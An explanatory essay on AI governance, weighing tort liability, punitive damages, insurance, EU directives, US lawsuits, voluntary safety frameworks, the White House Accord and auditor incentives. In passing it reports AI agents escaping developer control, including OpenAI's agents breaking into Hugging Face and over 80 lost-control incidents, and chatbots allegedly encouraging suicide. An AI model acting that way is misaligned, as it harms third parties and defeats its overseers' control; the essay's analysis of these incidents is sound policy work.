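Outside audits and government tests are both ways of choosing an AI company's precautions for it. Supporters of liability would leave that choice to the company and make it pay for any harm. The company that sells a CV ranker has seen the training data, the test results and the customers' complaints, while an official who writes rules for it has seen little of this. The official might require an expensive bias test that finds nothing and overlook a cheap repair. A company that must compensate the applicants it harms will look for the cheap repair itself, and will keep spending on safety as long as each extra euro prevents at least a euro of harm.

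The law professor Gabriel Weil takes this argument furthest in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law is the law of compensation for wrongs such as injuries. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no share in the profits. Liability also doesn't require a list of high-risk uses or a compute threshold. A companion chatbot that falls outside the EU AI Act's eight areas, or a distilled model too small for California's frontier law, can still lead to a lawsuit if it hurts somebody.

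### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. American judges sometimes apply a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

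where P is best understood as the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone blasting with dynamite. Courts apply strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI development similarly.

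Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for injuries caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Lawyers often call this strict liability, because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. But in many American states, a victim who claims that a design was defective must show that a safer one was available at reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. American courts developed these rules for physical goods and have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

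The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether a company sells a product. Suppose a system would earn $30 million and, even with every reasonable precaution, cause $50 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so it sells the system and the public bears the $50 million. Under strict liability, the company would expect to lose $20 million, so it would not sell the system. However, strict liability can discourage a useful product when much of the benefit goes to people other than the seller, as with a medical program that saves lives but earns little.

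### Shavell's four conditions

The standard way to choose between liability and regulation comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984). The choice depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers of most AI products know more about the risks than a regulator does, which favours liability, as with the CV ranker. The case for liability is less clear for frontier models, whose developers discover some abilities only after training or release. A regulator that receives incident reports from all five frontier laboratories could learn of a danger before some of the laboratories do.

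Companies that cause harm may never be sued, which is a reason to favour regulation, especially when AI does small amounts of harm to many people. The hypothetical ranking system introduced earlier wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year, who lose an average of €3,000 each, or €600,000 in total. Few of them will discover the error, and hiring a lawyer could cost more than €3,000. If four of them sue and win, the company pays €12,000. A repair that costs €100,000 a year and halves the errors would save the applicants €300,000 but the company only €6,000, so the company would not make it. Class actions, in which many people sue together, reduce this problem where the law permits them, but they do not help if nobody notices the harm or if the culprit is an anonymous criminal with a stolen model.

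Liability usually costs less to administer than advance rules, because courts become involved only after something goes wrong, while advance rules cost money even when every product is safe. If 200 companies each spend $500,000 a year on compliance, the total is $100 million, whereas three lawsuits at $5 million each would cost $15 million. Advance rules cost less when injuries are common, since thousands of separate trials about one chatbot would cost far more than a single safety rule.

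Shavell concluded that the choices societies have made between liability and regulation are broadly rational. His framework supports liability for some AI harms more than for others. Liability works well when a solvent company's faulty medical program injures an identifiable patient. It works badly for discrimination that goes unnoticed, and worst for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

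### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces the expected loss by 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, for a net gain to society of $30 million. But a company with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so under strict liability the precaution reduces its expected payment by only 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million. The company would spend $20 million to save $5 million, so it declines.

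Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell covers in *Liability for accidents* (2008). It is less severe under a negligence rule. A company that takes the precaution has acted with reasonable care and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so spending the $20 million removes the whole 1% chance of having to pay.

| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does it spend the $20 million? |
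|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $3 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |

Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that the precaution existed and what it would have achieved. Victims could not prove that the developer should have used a precaution that only the developer knew about.

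The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, so mainly start-ups would be unable to cover a loss of this size. But victims could collect much less than a company's market value before the disaster, because its shares would be worth much less afterwards. A $10 trillion loss would exceed any developer's resources. If a catastrophe killed most of humanity, there might be no courts left to hear a claim.

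### Punitive damages, insurance and minimum assets

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary liability cannot deal with catastrophic losses, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios in which compensation would be impossible. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. This would make developers pay for a possible catastrophe in advance.

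In a simplified version, a developer's way of testing agents carries a 10% chance of an incident that costs $100 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. Since the developer will be in court only if the smaller incident happens, the court has to divide by the chance of that incident:

punitive damages = (0.0001 × $10 trillion) ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

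On average, the developer then pays 10% of $10 billion, which equals the $1 billion of risk it imposed on everyone else.

The arithmetic works, but the inputs are hard to obtain. If one expert witness put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award could be $100 billion or $1 billion, and no accident record would show which estimate was right. American law would also have to change because, as Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and the award in this example is a hundred times the compensation.

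Punitive damages could also lead developers to prevent the wrong incidents. A company might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the chance of catastrophe, and everyone else would lose the warning those accidents provide. Weil concedes this, and replies in the same essay that the formula should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Damages would then be high for an agent that escaped its developer's control and low for a chatbot that gave bad tax advice. This is sensible, but it requires the court to make another estimate that specialists would dispute. The judgment-proof problem also remains, because a developer with $1 billion in assets cannot pay a $10 billion award.

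Weil therefore combines it with compulsory insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a plan in which the required cover would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. In the original example, an insurer that covers the full $10 billion must charge at least $100 million without the precaution, but could charge $50 million with it. The developer would save $50 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer takes the precaution. Otherwise the insurer will charge everyone the same, and an insured developer will have even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

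Insurers may also be unable to cover the largest losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the company's present policy may not provide "sufficient coverage". A company listing risks for investors has reason to be pessimistic, since shareholders can sue over a risk it left out, but insurers do lack the accident records they normally use to calculate premiums.

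Nuclear power offers a partial model for AI liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and must contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Congress decides how to compensate any further losses. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because all of them would pay for one company's disaster. But a cap would leave the judgment-proof problem in place for losses above it. Liability also supplements advance rules in the nuclear industry, where operators need a licence and accept government inspectors.

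A minimum-assets rule is simpler. If developers had to hold $5 billion before training a dangerous model, every lawful developer in the example would take the precaution. But the rule would exclude start-ups, however careful they were, and would do nothing about losses far above $5 billion. Critics of licensing complain that its fees favour large companies, and this rule would favour them more. Holding executives personally liable would also make more money available for compensation. The Florida Attorney General seeks this against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a lawsuit over ChatGPT. Personal liability may make executives more careful, but their fortunes are tiny compared with a catastrophic loss.

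The repairs can therefore extend liability from losses of millions of dollars to losses of some billions. For much larger losses, an insurer or a regulator has to check the precautions before a disaster happens, and having the necessary expertise matters more than which of the two does the checking.

### Proving what went wrong

An injured person must normally show that the defendant's carelessness or defective product caused the harm, but a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. The ranking software may combine thousands of details in ways its own engineers cannot explain, and several companies may have contributed. In the supermarket example, the software company can blame an update to the language model, the model's developer can blame the software company's instructions, and both can say that a recruiter made the final decision. Courts can often order one of several wrongdoers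 to pay the full amount and let it recover a share from the others, but the applicant must first prove that the company was one of the wrongdoers.

Uncertainty about causes can distort what companies pay even when the court has good statistics. Suppose a faulty system for ranking job applicants rejects 100 qualified people, and evidence shows that 40 of them would have been hired without the fault, though nobody can tell which 40. Each of those 40 lost €3,000, so the fault caused €120,000 of harm. A claimant in an ordinary civil case must show that the defendant more probably than not caused the loss. Each applicant has only a 40% chance of being one of the 40, so all 100 lose their cases and the company pays nothing. If the figure were 60, all 100 could win, and the company would pay €300,000 for €180,000 of harm.

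Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, surveys the economic case for such thresholds and for the alternative, proportional liability. Under a proportional rule, each of the 100 applicants would receive 40% of €3,000, or €1,200. The company would pay €120,000, which equals the harm it caused, although 60 people would receive money for a loss they did not suffer. The proportional rule gives companies the right incentive, but courts have accepted it only in limited types of case.

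### The two European directives

The European Union has tried to make proof easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

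Suppose the stroke-detection program is on sale in France and misses a stroke, leaving a patient disabled. The patient has to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its test results and logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. It also presumes a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

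A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after sale while it still controls the product, for example through updates or continued learning. It generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI because developers often cannot predict how a model will fail.

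Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so job applicants whom a CV ranker wrongly rejects cannot claim under it. They must usually rely on discrimination law, normally in a claim against the employer rather than the software's developer.

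The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people harmed by recruitment and credit systems. It covered fault-based claims, including those for discrimination. A rejected job applicant would have had to show that a company had breached a duty, such as the AI Act's requirement for representative data, that the breach had probably influenced the system's ranking of applicants, and that the ranking had led to the rejection. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the ranking, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU liability law therefore does least for the victims of recruitment and credit systems, which are central examples in the AI Act.

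### Lawsuits in the United States

American claimants have mostly had to rely on laws that predate commercial chatbots. In an early case, a mother sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

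Similar cases against OpenAI are now before a court in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen by October 2026 and then filed four more. California's courts have combined many of them into one proceeding, which saves some of the cost of separate trials. One claimant is Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. Habib told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

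These families will find causation hard to prove because a suicide usually has several causes. They must also show that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker when a user has told the chatbot about the danger. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes such a claim by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

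State governments can sue without proving that a particular person was injured. Florida sued OpenAI this way in June 2026, alleging negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these suits mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety that its products lacked. Judges in nine states will now consider many of the same claims and may disagree, so liability can produce a patchwork of rules as easily as state legislation can.

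California's suit of 16 November concerns a different kind of danger. It follows the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. It seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state counts more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. At one violation per incident, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion.

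The attack did limited damage, so compensating Hugging Face alone would not reflect the danger that California describes. Weil's punitive damages are designed for this situation. The state is using penalties and court orders for a similar purpose, and the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the economic case for liability by arguing that the public should not bear the cost of protection from OpenAI's experiments. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). However, courts have long held, at least in negligence cases, that a whole industry can be careless.

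Four days earlier, four nonprofit organisations had asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings by the companies' own leaders, including the statement in Anthropic's filing about the limits of insurance. The organisations must show that they themselves lost money or property, and they say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, which gives theirs some support.

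Even if the organisations can sue, they are asking for an order to stop development rather than for compensation. Such an order would be an advance rule, and a judge would have to decide which models it covered and when work could resume. A court has no testing staff and hears only the evidence that the parties bring, so it is less suited to that task than the regulators that supporters of liability hope to avoid.

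### Using liability and regulation together

Weil wrote the 2024 essay in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation exists. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and liability misses injurers who are never sued or cannot pay. His result suggests a more permanent role for liability alongside regulation.

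A regulator that knows about the $20 million precaution can require the company with $1 billion in assets to take it. But suppose the company's engineers also know of a $1 million repair, unknown to the regulator, that would cut the chance of disaster by a further 0.2 percentage points. Under liability, the repair is worthwhile for the company because it reduces the company's expected loss by 0.002 × $1 billion, or $2 million.

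That benefit disappears if obeying the regulator protects a company from lawsuits, as federal approval of a medical device did in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Legislators who want both systems to work should therefore treat safety rules as a minimum and let courts decide whether a company should have done more. The SAFE AI Act draft would combine federal standards with liability. Companies correctly object that they could follow every rule and still lose in court, but they are also the ones who know about the $1 million repair.

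Advance rules can also supply the evidence that victims lack. The logs and technical documentation that the AI Act requires could help a patient prove a defect, and a breach of the Act could lead a court to presume one. Postponing the high-risk rules therefore also weakens the new Product Liability Directive.

Lawsuits can make companies less willing to disclose problems. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports about its agents. In it, the state alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. A company that expects its reports to be cited in a lawsuit has a reason to publish fewer. Mandatory incident reporting limits what companies can withhold, and the state frontier laws already require it for the most serious incidents.

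## Voluntary standards, company commitments and private auditors

One argument for voluntary governance, in which companies follow safety rules that no law imposes on them, is that a company may disclose more about its failures when nobody can use the disclosure to sue or fine it. Another is that companies can change their rules faster than governments can. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the delay took effect eight months later, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety policy within weeks of an unexpected test result. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson has said an earlier House task force's ideas for AI law were "rendered obsolete" by new technology.

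Supporters of voluntary rules, like supporters of liability, want to draw on what developers know about their own products. They add that a company can apply one policy in every country where it operates, which no state law can do. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) accepts that the risks of frontier models are global and that no single state, company or international organisation can manage them all. But a company can drop a precaution as quickly as it added it, so the case for voluntary governance depends on whether companies keep the precautions they find burdensome.

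Voluntary governance can mean a technical standard, a company's commitment or outside verification. A standard describes good practice for any organisation that wants to adopt it, while a commitment states what a particular company will do. A company can commit to a standard without letting anyone check, and an auditor can truthfully confirm that a company has kept a commitment too weak to protect anyone.

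### What the standards require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose the maker of the CV ranker adopts it. To govern, the company decides who is responsible for the ranker and who can stop its sale. To map, it records how employers will use the ranker and which applicants it could harm. It then measures those harms, for example by comparing how often the ranker rejects equally qualified men and women. To manage them, it decides which problems to fix first and whether to sell the ranker.

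NIST divides these functions into 72 more specific outcomes, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. If the ranker rejected 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, the company could record the gap, judge it tolerable and still say it uses the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is more formal, and a company can obtain a certificate for it. To qualify, the company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and study how its systems could affect people and society. It must compare its precautions with a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An outside certifier examines the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly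 checks.

The certifier examines how the company manages AI rather than testing the product. Suppose the ranker's maker decides that its software may wrongly reject up to 5% of qualified applicants, measures 4%, and files the result properly. It can get the certificate, while a competitor whose software wrongly rejects only 1% can fail because it keeps poor records.

Private auditors can miss fraud, as one did in the medical device industry. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The manufacturer was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. The fraud came to light in 2010, after surgeons had put the company's implants into hundreds of thousands of women.

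Certifying a company's process still has some value for software, because a test of the ranker may be out of date after the next update, and a company with a sound process will test that update too. A buyer who wants to know whether the ranker works needs both the certificate and the test results.

### How frontier safety frameworks work

NIST and ISO wrote their standards for any organisation that uses AI. Frontier developers have also written their own safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The company sets the level of each dangerous capability that would require stronger safeguards and tests its models against that level, as the EU's code of practice now also requires. If a model reaches that level, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company must add those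 safeguards before release.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes such a test. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk and that anything below 2.8 times would be acceptable. Because the result was close to the lower limit, and in light of other tests, the company could not rule out that the model would add significant risk. It therefore released the model with filters that block answers about such weapons and with tighter security against theft.

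This rule is more precise than the EU AI Act's requirement that risk be "acceptable", and it depends on tested capability instead of a compute threshold. But Anthropic chose which danger to test for, designed the test, set the limits and interpreted the result. A written plan is only a rough substitute for a working weapon, so a wrong limit could also go unnoticed.

### Whether companies keep their promises

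In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their abilities and limits. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the file of numbers that a thief would copy, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

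These scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it gets zero, and some secrecy about security is reasonable. The study therefore shows that after about two years outsiders could not confirm that 11 companies had protected their models, but not that the companies had left them unprotected.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025. The promise produced documents of a kind that hardly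 existed before 2023, some from companies that had previously shown little interest in the subject.

The frameworks often lack detail. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Most companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or which capabilities would make them pause development. Without a specified limit, a company can hardly break a promise to stay below it. A low score does not mean that a company has broken its commitments, and industries such as aviation are a demanding comparison for a field this young.

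Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish the model's safety information. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its promises. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks when keeping to them became difficult. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promised to announce any such change. A month later, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some of its own employees. In February 2026 it dropped its framework's central promise not to train a more capable model unless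 it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping by itself while less careful developers carried on would not help.

That argument may well be right, and some early promises were probably bad rules that deserved to be dropped. It also supports binding rules, because a law can make competitors stop too. The published frameworks at least let critics see what had changed. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, though it still allows them to make the change.

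### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. The White House's later statements list SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year.

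Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use for risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and will try to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the problems are fixed. Break-ins were a current concern because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which models reached systems they should not have, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

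The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House's wording on the board is weaker, saying only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

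Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A developer that tests for cyberattack abilities once a year could pass, just as it could under a law that only requires it to follow its own framework. The four layers do not include publishing the auditor's findings. The internal team may not be enough either. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

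Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. His list of agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI did not include the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers. Still, six competing companies have now publicly accepted that outsiders should examine their safety controls, so they will find it harder to argue that a law requiring this is unworkable.

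### Regulatory markets and the Californian audit laws

Private auditors could also enforce rules that a government sets. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write their own rules and tests and compete for clients. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly.

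Suppose a government decides that AI agents acting for bank customers may make at most one unauthorised payment in every 100,000. One private regulator requires a person to approve large payments, while another runs software that monitors every agent. The first regulator's clients make 10 million payments in a year, of which 300 are unauthorised, when the limit was 100. Officials can suspend that regulator's licence without understanding how it works. This arrangement would help a government that cannot hire enough engineers. A regulator that found a cheaper method would also win clients.

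The method works much less well for rare disasters. If one regulator's clients together run a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's run a 1 in 10,000 chance, there is about a 99% chance that neither group will have caused one after ten years. The two regulators' records would then look identical, even though one group was ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe. For such risks, officials would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise that the market was meant to replace.

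California adopted part of the idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must explain which tests and measurements they will use, and the agency will write procedures for suspending any organization that proves incompetent or compromised. An analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 813* calls these organizations "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum.

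But the state neither sets the outcomes nor requires companies to hire a verifier, and Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on it doing both. An earlier draft would have created a commission to write voluntary safety standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. The final law instead has working groups that help identify standards.

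The bill's March 2025 version offered a much larger reward for using a verifier, because it gave certified AI products immunity from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A patient injured by a certified medical program could have lost the right to compensation because a private firm had approved the program. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A company can use the audit as evidence that it took care, and the patient can argue that the auditor missed something.

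AB 1405 requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. People will be able to report misconduct, and the agency running the register can remove an auditor from it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, as Citizen Portal reports. The complaint has some force, since a register could make a poor auditor look official. The delay gives the agency time to develop such standards, but it also lets anybody sell these audits for more than two years.

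### Who pays the auditor

Credit-rating agencies show how an auditor can fail even when it knows its subject. Before the financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities both chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top grade in 2006. Falling house prices and bad models contributed to the downgrades, but an agency that graded more strictly would also have lost business.

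SB 813 allows a company to pay its own verifier at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This prevents an open bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a more lenient verifier the next year, which was the problem with the rating agencies.

Job offers are another temptation for auditors, because AI laboratories pay far more than most auditing firms can. A draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

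An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. The new rules assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

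| Arrangement | Must companies use an auditor? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | They have promised to | The company | The company |
| SB 813 | No | The company | Usually the company |
| Regulatory markets | Yes | The company, among licensed firms | The company |
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | Chance | A central fund |

Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from a frontier model. A second engineer can check a smoke reading by repeating it, and nobody can yet check a judgment about loss of control that way. Random assignment also requires several competent auditors, and there may be only a few for five frontier laboratories. But a government could collect an audit fee from every large developer, choose the auditors itself and pay another team to repeat some of the tests. This would require no new science, but it would require a law, because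 a company that sets up its own audit will rarely give up the right to choose the auditor.

### The dispute over binding standards

Thirteen days before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined 19 other organisations and five individuals in a letter to US Senate leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for safety standards that the government would write and enforce, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They accepted that voluntary transparency had brought progress, but argued that companies decide how far it goes. As evidence they cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts.

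The administration takes the opposite view. At the announcement of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the models were so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect. That is an odd defence of the accord, because its third layer is an outside inspection. Londono (2026) makes a more careful case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcoming the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, while acknowledging that it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg described it as a start that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*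 (2026).

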